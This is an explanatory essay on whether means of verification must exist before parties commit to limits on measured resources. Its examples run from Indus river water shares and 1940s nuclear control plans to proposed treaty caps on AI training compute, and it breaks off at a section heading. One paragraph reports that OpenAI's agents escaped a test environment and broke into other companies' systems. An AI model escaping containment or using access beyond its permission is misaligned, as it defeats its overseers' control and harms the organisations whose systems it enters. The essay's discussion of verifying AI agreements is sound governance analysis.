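# Whether verification must come before commitment in agreements on measured resources

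## What it means to limit a quantity and to check the limit

In May 2022, politicians in Sindh, the province at the lower end of Pakistan's Indus river, said that nobody could account for 16,000 cusecs (cubic feet per second) of water between the Taunsa barrage and the Guddu barrage downstream. The newspaper Dawn reported that one of the politicians, Nisar Ahmed Khuhro, blamed the lack of telemetry, automatic sensors that would send readings to all parties.

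Pakistan's provinces agreed in 1991 on how to divide the river, but thirty-one years later they still disagreed about how much water was passing each barrage. Many other agreements also cover a measured resource, meaning something that the parties limit or share by quantity. Governments have limited the tonnage of warships and the yield of nuclear tests, and some researchers now propose limits on the computing used to train AI systems. Each agreement gives every party a number, and someone then has to check whether the parties keep to it. People disagree about whether the means of checking should exist before the parties accept the numbers or can come later. Part of this disagreement comes from using the same words for different things, so the terms need careful definition.

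### Commitment, monitoring, verification and enforcement

A commitment is a party's formal acceptance of a quota, a ceiling or a duty to deliver. Monitoring is the collection of data on the quantity that the agreement limits. Verification is the parties' use of those data to judge whether one of them complies, in a way the others can trust. Enforcement is what then happens to a party in breach.

UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, likewise defines verification as gathering and analysing information to reach a judgement about compliance. The institute's later background paper, *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), describes verification as an agreed process and notes that the judgement is often political, because states weigh more than the data. SIPRI's *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm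 peace research institute, divides the process into more steps. After monitoring, analysts process and study the data and decide whether an event looks like a violation. Officials then evaluate how much it matters, and the government responds, a step SIPRI places outside verification. The study also expects people to agree fairly easily on what the evidence is but to have far more trouble agreeing on what it means.

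Each of the four can exist without the next. States signed the Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925, but by UNIDIR's account the UN General Assembly gave it something like a verification mechanism only from 1980. Monitoring without verification is common on rivers. *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*, Paisley and Henshaw's survey of shared waters, distinguishes data held by a national agency, which outsiders may need a special arrangement to see, from data that all the states on a river compile together. A state that gauges its own canals and keeps the log to itself is monitoring, but its neighbours cannot use the log to judge whether it is complying. Even when verification works perfectly, a party that does not mind getting caught has little reason to stop if there is no enforcement.

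Verification also depends on commitment, because without an obligation there is nothing to judge compliance against. Monitoring is possible without a commitment, since satellites can photograph missile fields whether or not a treaty limits missiles. Taken literally, then, verification can never come before commitment, but the means of verifying can, including gauges, tested methods, trained inspectors and an agreed record of past quantities.

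### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the warships in a navy or the AI chips in a country. A flow is an amount that passes over a period, such as the water going through a barrage. The difference affects when each can be measured. An inspector who arrives a month late can still count the ships in a harbour, provided nobody has moved them. But if no one measured the water as it passed, there will be only indirect evidence of how much there was.

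A quota on a flow can fix either the rate or the total for a season. Cusecs measure the rate, and sixteen thousand of them make about 450 cubic metres per second, or some 39 million cubic metres over a full day. If the quota fixes only the seasonal total, an upstream party can ruin a crop by holding water back in the sowing weeks and still meet the quota by releasing it after the harvest.

Limits on computing could take either form. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two violations that states might want to detect: a data centre with more computing capacity than an agreement allows (a stock), and a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, that uses more arithmetic operations than the agreement allows (a flow). Counting the chips in a data centre does not show how they have been used, and Wasil and colleagues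 think inspectors there would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run.

Either kind of limit is usually harder to check than a complete ban. A single sighting proves that a ban has been violated, but an inspector checking a ceiling of 100 missiles has to be confident of the whole count. UNIDIR reports that this difference encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles altogether in their 1987 treaty rather than let a few remain.

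### Declared quantities and baselines

Most agreements start from declared quantities, which are figures the parties report about themselves. These may be wrong through carelessness or on purpose. A checked quantity is one that somebody else has measured or confirmed. The two can differ widely. In the Pakistani dispute, Sindh reported 47,000 cusecs at Guddu, where a parliamentary subcommittee measured 37,000, according to Dawn's *Sindh deprived of 46pc, Balochistan 84pc of water share* (2022). Punjab, the province upstream, objected to the measurements, so even the checked figure did not settle the dispute.

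The first declaration usually matters most because it sets the baseline, the agreed figure for what each party holds or uses at the start. UNIDIR gives the example of a treaty that starts from 35,000 troops and requires a cut of 10 per cent a year for five years. Without the baseline, the parties can't work out how many troops to cut. Even with it, they need to be clear about what the 10 per cent refers to. Cutting 10 per cent of the original number each year leaves 17,500 troops after five years, while cutting 10 per cent of the previous year's total leaves about 20,700.

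A false baseline does more damage than an unclear one. Suppose the party had 31,500 troops but declared 35,000. It would then meet the first year's cut without sending any soldiers home, and all its later reports could be accurate. Some treaties accept the parties' opening figures as given, while others let the parties negotiate over them or send inspectors to confirm them.

In principle, an absolute ceiling needs no baseline, but in practice the parties still want to know how much each must reduce and which items they should expect to find. Agreeing on this information can be hard. In the Vienna talks on cutting troops in Europe, the two sides could not agree on a common data base, and for years this was a prominent obstacle to progress. The American and Soviet negotiators of SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, did agree on one, and SIPRI counts this as one of the treaty's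 important achievements.

### How large a shortfall has to be before anyone can see it

Measurements also differ when both parties are honest. Suppose two parties measure the same flow of 60,000 cusecs, one upstream and one downstream, each with a standard error of 5 per cent, or 3,000 cusecs. Roughly two readings in three fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95 in 100 fall within two.

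Now the parties compare readings. Both readings scatter, so the difference between them scatters more than either does alone. It scatters less than the two errors added together would suggest, because independent errors sometimes cancel. The rule for combining them, which NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* sets out for the American standards agency, is to square the errors, add the squares and take the root:

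√(5² + 5²) = √50 ≈ 7.1 per cent

That is about 4,200 cusecs. Twice that is about 8,500 cusecs, or 14 per cent, and the two readings will differ by up to this much on about 95 days in 100 even if no water is lost. A downstream party that reads 8 per cent less than its neighbour therefore cannot tell from that one comparison whether it has lost any water. A gap of 16,000 cusecs would be too large to explain by scatter, but a river can also lose water for reasons other than theft.

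Five per cent is a realistic figure. The Groundwater Project's *Measurement Errors in Synoptic Surveys* puts the error of river gauging usually at 3 to 6 per cent, though it can range from 2 to 20. In its example, the upstream gauge reads 30 cubic metres per second and the downstream gauge 28, each plus or minus 6 per cent. The difference of 2 is too small to distinguish from measurement error. It is also smaller than the combined margin under NIST's rule, which is about 2.5.

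Raising the threshold for a complaint reduces false accusations but misses more real shortfalls. If the downstream party complains whenever the apparent shortfall exceeds 14 per cent, an honest neighbour will face eight or nine false accusations in a year of daily readings. A threshold of 7 per cent would produce nearly sixty. But with the higher threshold, a true shortfall of exactly 14 per cent will trigger a complaint only half the time. Arms control has the same problem. SALT II forbade the parties to increase the throw-weight of an existing missile (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent, and SIPRI thought the techniques of the day might establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence.

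Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not bias. If the errors are independent from day to day, the average of thirty daily comparisons has a standard error of about 1.3 per cent, which is small enough to reveal a steady shortfall of 3 per cent. But if a badly placed gauge reads 10 per cent low every day, the monthly average is also 10 per cent low. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has put the standard error of a whole year's flow in one American canal at 0.11 per cent, but warns that this figure covers only random error and assumes that the measurements have no bias. Two parties who distrust each other are likely to dispute that assumption.

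Checking can still be useful. UNIDIR considers complete certainty unattainable and unnecessary, and asks whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a violation large enough to matter, early enough for the other parties to act. But negotiators who settle on a 5 per cent cut before anyone knows how accurate the gauges are may have agreed to a cut that no daily reading can confirm.

### Four meanings of "in place"

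When people say that verification is or is not in place, they may mean any of four things.

People who say a limit can be verified may mean that someone has designed a method on paper that ought to work. Such a design can exist well before a treaty. Before and during negotiations for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, an international group of scientists helped devise its monitoring. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for checking AI agreements that no state has yet signed.

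They may mean that someone has tested it, preferably against people trying to cheat. Several of those ten methods have not reached that stage. The ones that depend on special chip features may need more research, and nobody yet knows how well some of them would work in practice.

They may mean that the parties have agreed to the method. A government may refuse to allow even a technically sound method on its territory. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from a Vienna centre that trains diplomats in the subject, distinguishes technical skills from diplomatic ones: technical experts have to make sure that a system is feasible, effective and acceptable to all parties, and diplomats have to negotiate it and put it into effect.

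Or they may mean that it is operating, with data coming in and someone reading them. UN-Water's *Progress on Transboundary Water Cooperation* (2024) applies this strict test to cooperation on shared rivers, lakes and aquifers, and finds that only 43 of 153 countries have operational arrangements for at least 90 per cent of the waters they share. (The count covers cooperation in general and does not single out gauging.)

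Parties can agree to limit a quantity before they have tried their method of checking the limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, and they agreed to exchange geological and seismic data so that each could check the other's tests. The exchange could not begin until the treaty was ratified, and the US Senate did not ratify it. SIPRI noted with some regret that the arrangement was still untested a decade later.

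Much of the argument over sequence comes from this ambiguity. A negotiator who insists on verification first may want only a tested method before anyone signs. Her opponent may think she wants inspectors at work before there is anything to inspect, and reject the demand as absurd. The sixteen principles of verification that the UN's Disarmament Commission drew up in 1988, which UNIDIR reprints, are compatible with both positions. Under one principle, negotiators should address verification from the outset and at every stage. Under another, they can judge whether a method is adequate only in the context of a particular agreement. Designing verification early is consistent with both principles, but neither specifies how much of it must be operating when the agreement is signed.

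### Three possible orders

The parties can put verification first, refusing to accept a limit until they have the means to check it. At a minimum, this requires a tested method. On the strictest reading, it requires a system that already collects data. They can put commitment first, accepting the limit and then building the gauges, inspectorates or sensors to check it. Or they can proceed in stages, starting with a limit that existing methods can check and tightening it as the methods improve.

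Negotiators usually work out verification together with the rest of a treaty, although they sometimes leave it until afterwards. UNIDIR says that postponing the details may make agreement easier but may also put the treaty's implementation at risk. For shared rivers, it is hard to tell whether data sharing leads to cooperation or results from it. Paisley and Henshaw report a widespread view that sharing data is the starting point for wider cooperation, but they also list a working cooperative arrangement among the things that make states more willing to share data.

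So general reasoning about trust does not show which order of verification and commitment works, and we have to rely more on the record of actual agreements. For each agreement, it matters what the parties could measure when they signed, what they built later, and who gained in the meantime.

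## The case for verification first

The usual argument for putting verification first is that holding back puts a party at a disadvantage if the others do not hold back too, and a party that cannot see what the others are doing has to plan for the possibility that they are cheating. A quota that nobody can check therefore favours whoever cheats, produces accusations that nobody can settle, and leaves people less willing to trust the next agreement. Proponents add that the time to get inspectors admitted is before signing, while the other side still wants something. Different people have made different parts of this argument, mostly in disputes over nuclear weapons and lately over AI.

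### Restraint that the other side may not share

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that states may refuse to limit their AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. For example, if badly secured AI systems would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, a state that secures its own systems weakens its own industry and still faces the danger from everyone else's. They add that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be backing away from strict AI rules for fear of falling behind. This is some evidence for their suggestion, though it concerns domestic law rather than treaties.

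American officials had a similar worry about the atomic bomb in 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) reports that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, thought the Soviets would be the stronger side if the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. But the report that came out of these discussions concluded that the United States would still be ahead if the scheme broke down early, because all the working plants were on American soil and the experience of running them was hard to pass on.

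Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory. Each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. To see where checking matters, suppose an agreement is worth 3 to each party if both keep it, and having no agreement is worth 1 to each. If only one party keeps its limit, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

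A party that cannot see the other does not have to assume the worst. If it puts the chance of cheating at q, keeping the agreement is worth 3(1 − q) on average, which is more than 1 as long as q is below two thirds. But if being cheated means a loss of 10, as it might with nuclear weapons, the average is 3(1 − q) − 10q, which is more than 1 only if q is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent. Above that, the party will stay out even if it thinks the other side is probably honest.

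Suppose a party is considering cheating an honest partner. Let d be the chance that the partner detects the cheating and drops its own restraint, so that both fall back to 1. Cheating yields 4(1 − d) + d on average, or 4 − 3d, and honesty yields 3, so cheating yields more only if d is below one third. Without any checking, d is zero and cheating is the better choice. If undetected cheating yielded 10 instead of 4, d would have to exceed 7/9, or about 78 per cent, to deter it. How much checking a party should want before it accepts a limit therefore depends heavily on what a successful cheat could gain.

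### Baruch's order of steps

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, and would license and inspect the rest. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that earlier attempts at simple renunciation had failed and that nobody would have faith in another. He also said that a country about to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

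Baruch proposed a treaty first, then working controls with punishments for violators, and then an end to bomb-making and the disposal of existing bombs. His plan does not always support the case for verification first, because he wanted the checks running before the United States gave anything up, not before anyone signed. Other countries would have been affected sooner, because one of the authority's earliest jobs was to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. Foreign governments would have opened their mines to it while the United States still had its bombs.

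Baruch had a practical reason for wanting the system in operation by then. He estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, and perhaps much faster if it had prepared in secret. An inspectorate that was still hiring staff would not have been much use. He also wanted the punishments fixed in advance, with no veto in the UN Security Council to protect an offender. The authority's monopoly was meant to make inspection simpler as well: if nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, the sight of one would be proof of a violation. (This is the advantage that a complete ban has over a ceiling.)

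Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had already proposed the reverse order. He called for destroying all stocks within three months and, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, made no provision for inspection.

The Soviets kept asking when the United States would give up its bombs. As Wu recounts, they never got a more precise answer than that it would happen once the safeguards in operation gave every state security. The majority on the UN commission proposed that the commission decide when each stage was complete, but it never drew up a schedule. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote of 31 December 1946, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. It was also unwilling to surrender its veto, and by early 1947 the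 plan had failed, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* relates. Because the two sides also disagreed over the veto, it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the order of steps. But Baruch's order did require the weaker party to trust that the stronger one would some day judge the controls good enough.

### Accusations that nobody can settle

Later critics' favourite example was the 1974 treaty on nuclear tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union had not ratified but had promised to observe, including its limit of 150 kilotons. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, called the treaty a symbol of what happens when governments make agreements before securing "ironclad verification requirements". American seismologists were estimating Soviet yields from thousands of miles away, with an uncertainty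 of a factor of two, so a test at exactly 150 kilotons could occasionally register as 300 or 75.

Heritage nevertheless thought it could show that the Soviets were cheating. Two explosions at the same site send their waves through the same rock, so analysts can compare their sizes far more reliably than they can convert either into kilotons. By Heritage's account, Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. If the earlier tests were at the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were at about 300. The later tests could have been within the limit only if the earlier ones were no more than about 75 kilotons, and Heritage did not believe the Soviet Union would have spent almost three years testing at half of what it was allowed.

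The arithmetic is sound, but the seismic readings are consistent with both compliance and cheating. Heritage chose between these explanations by looking at Soviet motives and the Soviet record under other treaties, and it conceded that nobody could prove a violation on scientific evidence alone. For the case for verification first, it is enough that people who suspected cheating and people who doubted it could look at the same seismograms and keep their views, whether or not a violation had occurred.

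Heritage also feared that checks added later could make things worse. The data exchange awaiting ratification included the yields of two past explosions in each testing area, so each side could calibrate its instruments. Nobody would verify those yields. If the Soviets understated them, every later Soviet test would look smaller than it was, much as an inflated initial troop count makes later cuts look real.

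Two parts of the Heritage paper give less support to the case for verification first. Heritage complained that Washington had let Moscow get away with breaches of the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. In some of those cases, instruments had detected radioactive debris outside the Soviet Union, but the Carter administration declined to call them clear violations, and better instruments would not have changed its mind. Heritage also opposed the limit itself. It held that the United States needed to test warheads above 150 kilotons even if verification became effective, and it concluded that the treaty "cannot be made verifiable". Because Heritage would have rejected even a verifiable treaty, its demand for ironclad checks is not really a view about whether verification should come first, though this does not affect the argument about seismograms.

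States that share a river can accuse each other even when neither has cheated or was suspected of cheating at first. A simple example shows why so many of the people Paisley and Henshaw describe want shared data first. Suppose a treaty gives the downstream state 40 per cent of a river's flow. The upstream state measures 60,000 cusecs and delivers 24,000. The downstream state's own gauge reads 66,000, so it expects 26,400. Both states are honest and have logs to support their readings, but their figures for the quota differ by 2,400 cusecs. In this case they need a common measurement early, because without one they have not agreed on what the quota is.

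### Bargaining before the signature

Before signing, a government can withhold something the other side wants until it gets inspections. After it has accepted the limit, it has to rely on the other side's goodwill. The years after 1974 seem to be an example. The United States was keeping to 150 kilotons, and the Soviet Union, by the Heritage Foundation's account, rejected all further talks on verification. It turned down an American proposal to measure each explosion directly by lowering a cable into the shaft beside the bomb. The example is imperfect, though, because the Reagan administration was still withholding ratification until verification improved, so it still had something to bargain with.

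Leverage can also shrink with time. In a secret memorandum of early 1946, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that American pre-eminence in atomic energy "will wane with the passage of time", and that the United States should therefore lead the effort to control it before other nations had the bomb. They thought a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years with outside help in getting the equipment, and fifteen to twenty without that help. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

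The same memorandum contained advice that was hard to reconcile with this. It said that progress "should not be hurried", and that Washington should disclose no specialised technology until it had a satisfactory solution to the problem of safeguards. That rule makes most sense for technical information, which a government cannot take back once disclosed. But the Chiefs also admitted that no realistic system of inspection was yet in sight. A government that waits for one loses leverage in the meantime, and the UN commission was still talking in 1948, when it reported a stalemate. The bargaining argument is therefore much stronger when tested methods are nearly ready than when they are years away. It also helps only a party whose signature the others need. A downstream province that wants a quota more than its neighbour does gains little by refusing to sign.

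### What the AI companies' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that society may need the option to buy time. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

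The signatories want tools, but they propose no limit on computing or anything else, and they do not write that limits must wait until the tools exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague. Someone who wanted to sign a treaty next year and build the checks afterwards could have signed the letter. Several signatories went further in their own comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" and thought it urgent to start building it, even if nobody ever needed to use it.

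A pause at OpenAI that month complicates the claim that no company can slow down alone, but it is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a standing ceiling that competitors might ignore. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models, according to Axios. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals, but it paused to deal with its own security failure.

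Baker and colleagues give another reason to build verification tools early. Crises such as the Cuban missile crisis have sometimes pushed even rivals to cooperate quickly, and governments in a crisis can use only the tools that already exist. Research and trials done now will determine whether those governments have a few immature options or many tested ones. This is an argument for preparing, and it would hold even if nobody could yet check the first limit well.

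### Agreeing on checks without a commitment to check

The weakest point in the case is the assumption that parties can agree on checks before they have a commitment to check. Inspection is intrusive, and a government that admits inspectors before there is a limit gets nothing in return. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that letting foreigners into American plants would go against accepted ideas about patents and trade secrets, and that no great power was likely to trust reports from inspectors of other nationalities anyway.

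Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the matter, raises a technical difficulty in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, its reply to the open letter. The paper argues that verification is feasible, but it asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check several kinds of rule while others work for only one. For example, a device that shows a group of chips is only running finished models may not be able to show that a permitted training run used the agreed code.

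Those who want verification first have two replies. One is to ask only for a tested method before commitment. Engineers can develop one without a treaty, starting with tools that would work under many possible rules. The firm Amodo is building a trial system on a rack of AI chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such equipment and publishes the results, including failures. A rival government would still have to agree to the method's use.

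The other reply, Baruch's, is to put the checks and the limit into one treaty and delay the limit until the checks work. That gives the inspectors a commitment to serve. It also means that at least one party signs before verifying, and that the party with the most to give up keeps it in the meantime.

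## The case for committing first

People who favor committing first think that few will work on checking a limit before it exists. A signed treaty gives inspectors a legal right of entry and governments a reason to pay for instruments. Until a treaty is signed, the parties go on using the resource as they please. Many who hold this view also think that governments keep most of their promises even when nobody is watching closely.

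### Gromyko's two papers

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch presented the American plan, Andrei Gromyko put two proposals to the same UN commission. A cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) summarises both. One was a draft convention whose signatories would promise not to use atomic weapons, forbid anyone to make or keep them, and destroy all stocks within three months of signature. The other, on the commission's own work, called for a committee to consider, among other things, how to police production, organise control and devise sanctions. Gromyko's proposals therefore addressed control, but they set a deadline for destroying the bombs and none for the controls.

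The United States was the only country with atomic bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union would have given up nothing visible, and nobody could yet check its promise not to build bombs. Gromyko, like Baruch, had proposed a sequence that required the other side to make the first large sacrifice.

Gromyko told the commission's control committee in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports him saying that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation among nations could make control work. He added that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so this would not have reassured anyone worried about Soviet violations.

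The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that such bans had failed before. According to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*, he recalled that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, but all the major states had kept researching both. This didn't violate the protocol, which banned the use of these weapons but not research into them. But it suggests that governments prepared for the worst when they could not see each other's laboratories.

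The commission's majority wanted the ban to be part of a treaty with full controls. According to UN records, a Soviet delegate complained almost two years after the commission began work that it could at least have concluded a ban by then. Neither side accepted the other's proposed sequence, so the episode is no evidence of how well either would have worked.

### Rights and budgets

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a commitment can lead to measurement. It required its members to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and to report how much they consumed each year. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that four years later only about half the members had fully met the reporting duty. A group of experts set up by the members found that most of the countries failing to report were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical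 help. The treaty organisation then worked hard to improve reporting, with some success.

Probably no one would have paid to count CFCs in a country that had no duty to report them. Without that duty, the members might not have learned how many governments were unable to count them. But committing first left the members without full figures from about half their number for at least four years.

Commitment can also give other governments grounds to demand inspections. Chayes and Chayes describe the pressure on North Korea, which had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It eventually signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and, in 1992, let inspectors in. Without the treaty, the other governments would have had no promise to hold it to. But the right of entry didn't last, as North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

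### Why states mostly keep their treaties

Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers, wrote *On Compliance* as an introduction to their larger study, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They concede that nobody can prove statistically that states usually keep their treaties. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that record. Their working assumption is that states generally tend to comply, and they give several reasons to find it plausible.

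One reason states tend to comply with treaties is that governments have limited time for making decisions. Once a treaty has become the rule, officials tend to follow it without reconsidering each month whether it still benefits them, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade colleagues who assume the government will comply. Another reason is that states negotiate treaties for years, often revising their view of their own interests as they do, so the result usually suits them reasonably well.

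A treaty also changes how others see an act. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with a military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences would have endangered the two countries' cooperation on everything else.

Chayes and Chayes believe that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, states fail to comply because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to do what they promised, or the change takes longer than expected. If Chayes and Chayes are right, a system designed to catch cheats targets the less common problem, and much of the money spent on it would be better spent on helping governments comply.

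Their main example of a deliberate violation is a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the national territory, and this one was 700 kilometres from the nearest border. For years the Soviet government called it a space-tracking station, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. The United States stayed in the treaty during that time. This is good evidence that persuasion can work. It is weak evidence for committing before verification is possible, because a building of that size is visible to satellites, while a canal gate opened slightly too wide at night is much easier to miss.

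### Treaties that ask little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply, but they argue that this is because most treaties require only small departures from what the states would have done anyway. They imagine a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras have cut their rehearsals by 75 per cent but make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a neighbouring district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments, too, choose agreements they expect to be able to keep.

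Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. SALT II let each side's stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Chayes and Chayes add in a footnote that the members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Stricter limits are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. In a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, Downs and colleagues find that the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. Even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

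The same reasoning shows why slow detection is a problem. Let G be what a cheat gains in each period before its partner notices, and L what it loses in each period after the partner retaliates. Let δ be the weight that a government gives to the next period relative to this one. If the partner notices after m periods and retaliates for good, the discounted gain is G(1 − δᵐ)/(1 − δ) and the discounted loss is Lδᵐ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

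G/L ≤ δᵐ/(1 − δᵐ)

Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. If the partner notices the cheating after one period, the right-hand side is 19, so retaliation deters a cheat whose gain per period is up to 19 times its later loss per period. The figure falls to 3.4 if detection takes five periods and to 1.5 if it takes ten.

This is a serious objection to committing first when quotas are strict. A province that has promised to take no more water than it already planned to will probably comply without gauges. If the quota forces its farmers to leave fields dry, G is large, and a good record of keeping easy treaties is a poor guide to what the province will do. Downs and colleagues cite the naval limits of the 1920s, under which the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

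They admit that the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are awkward for their argument, because these required deep cuts but made no provision for punishing violators. They answer that the Soviet political system, whose behaviour would have served as the comparison, no longer existed. The treaties also gave each side extensive inspection rights, so they offer little support for committing first.

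### What waiting costs

While negotiators wait for good instruments, the parties keep using the resource. Suppose two states share an aquifer that holds 200 units of water, and each year they pump out 10 units more than rain replaces. If they wait eight years for meters before agreeing to a limit, they will lose 80 units. An unmetered limit that removed only half the excess would have saved 40 of them. Such a limit works well if both states cut back a little. If one state makes the whole cut, the other can pump out the water it saved, and the state that cut back may regret signing.

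Some people who ask for better checks may not want an agreement at all. In *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a guide to three decades of nuclear test ban talks, Schmalberger (1991) observes that the verification issue can "hide a lack of political will to conclude a treaty". Chayes and Chayes offer a possible example. The United States had long insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, but drew back from the demand after Moscow accepted virtually unlimited inspection in 1987.

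That looks bad for the Americans, though there may be a more innocent explanation. Inspection is usually mutual, and some officials may have thought seriously about Soviet inspectors in American plants only once inspections became likely. Nobody can tell from the demand alone whether a government wants no treaty or is honestly afraid of being cheated.

### Proposals to cap computing by treaty

An early draft treaty for a global cap on computing also puts commitment before verification. Its parties would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to develop, and would regulate those above 10²¹. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. The parties would report their own large concentrations of chips, but they would promise only to negotiate a protocol for outside inspection in good faith. They would also negotiate the creation of an international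 agency after signing. When the treaty took effect, nobody would yet be entitled to check the parties' reports or their compliance with the cap.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on AI systems far more capable than people, is more optimistic about the checks. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier technical paper claimed that inspectors could start visiting data centres "almost immediately with current technology". They would count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras.

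That claim covers only the counting of chips in places that inspectors know about and can enter. MIRI says that showing what the chips are doing, and what the resulting AI systems can do, both need more research. The claim is also only about technology. MIRI acknowledges that physical access would require a tighter and more detailed agreement, which governments have not yet reached.

Both sides can use this point. If access is the main obstacle, a signed treaty would remove it. But if the counting technique is ready, governments could try it at a few sites before accepting any ceiling, as supporters of verification first would want. MIRI wants the research on harder checks done now, so it is not arguing that governments should sign and work out the rest later.

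The argument about delay is stronger for AI than for most measured resources, because waiting could make the checks harder. In a separate post about cheating, MIRI estimates that perhaps a few hundred researchers are critical to the most advanced work, few enough for inspectors to track. Once AI systems can do that research themselves, watching the people will no longer be enough. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

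### When the monitoring does not come

This argument depends on monitoring arriving after the parties sign, which does not always happen. From 1954, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea. They tightened the limits several times, but nobody could easily measure what a captain released in mid-ocean, and Downs and colleagues report that discharges were three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978, 24 years after the first limits, governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which officials could check in port, and almost every owner complied.

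Chayes and Chayes attribute the change to politics, as environmental groups gained strength and the large oil companies stopped siding with the shippers. Downs and colleagues give more weight to the power to detain a ship without the right certificate, since detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. On either account, the 1954 commitment seems unlikely to have produced good measurements by itself.

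When governments fail to report, Chayes and Chayes usually blame a lack of staff or a low priority at home, and they recommend help. Fisheries are a harder case for this explanation. Downs and colleagues point out that rich states could have afforded to monitor their catches under the fishing agreements but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others were likely to ignore the rules. Money and training can help a state that is unable to measure, but they will do much less for one that gains from the lack of measurements.

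MIRI expects fear to overcome this. It thinks leaders who believed advanced AI might kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections, spend billions of dollars improving them, and threaten to destroy the data centres of anyone who refused. That may be true of leaders who share the belief, but a government that doubted the danger would have the usual reasons to delay. MIRI also allows for chips that inspectors never find, guessing that there could be between 10,000 and 500,000 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent. Under its proposed agreement, developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations. If each hidden chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 10,000 of them could pass that threshold in about 42 minutes.

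## The case for building limits and checks in stages

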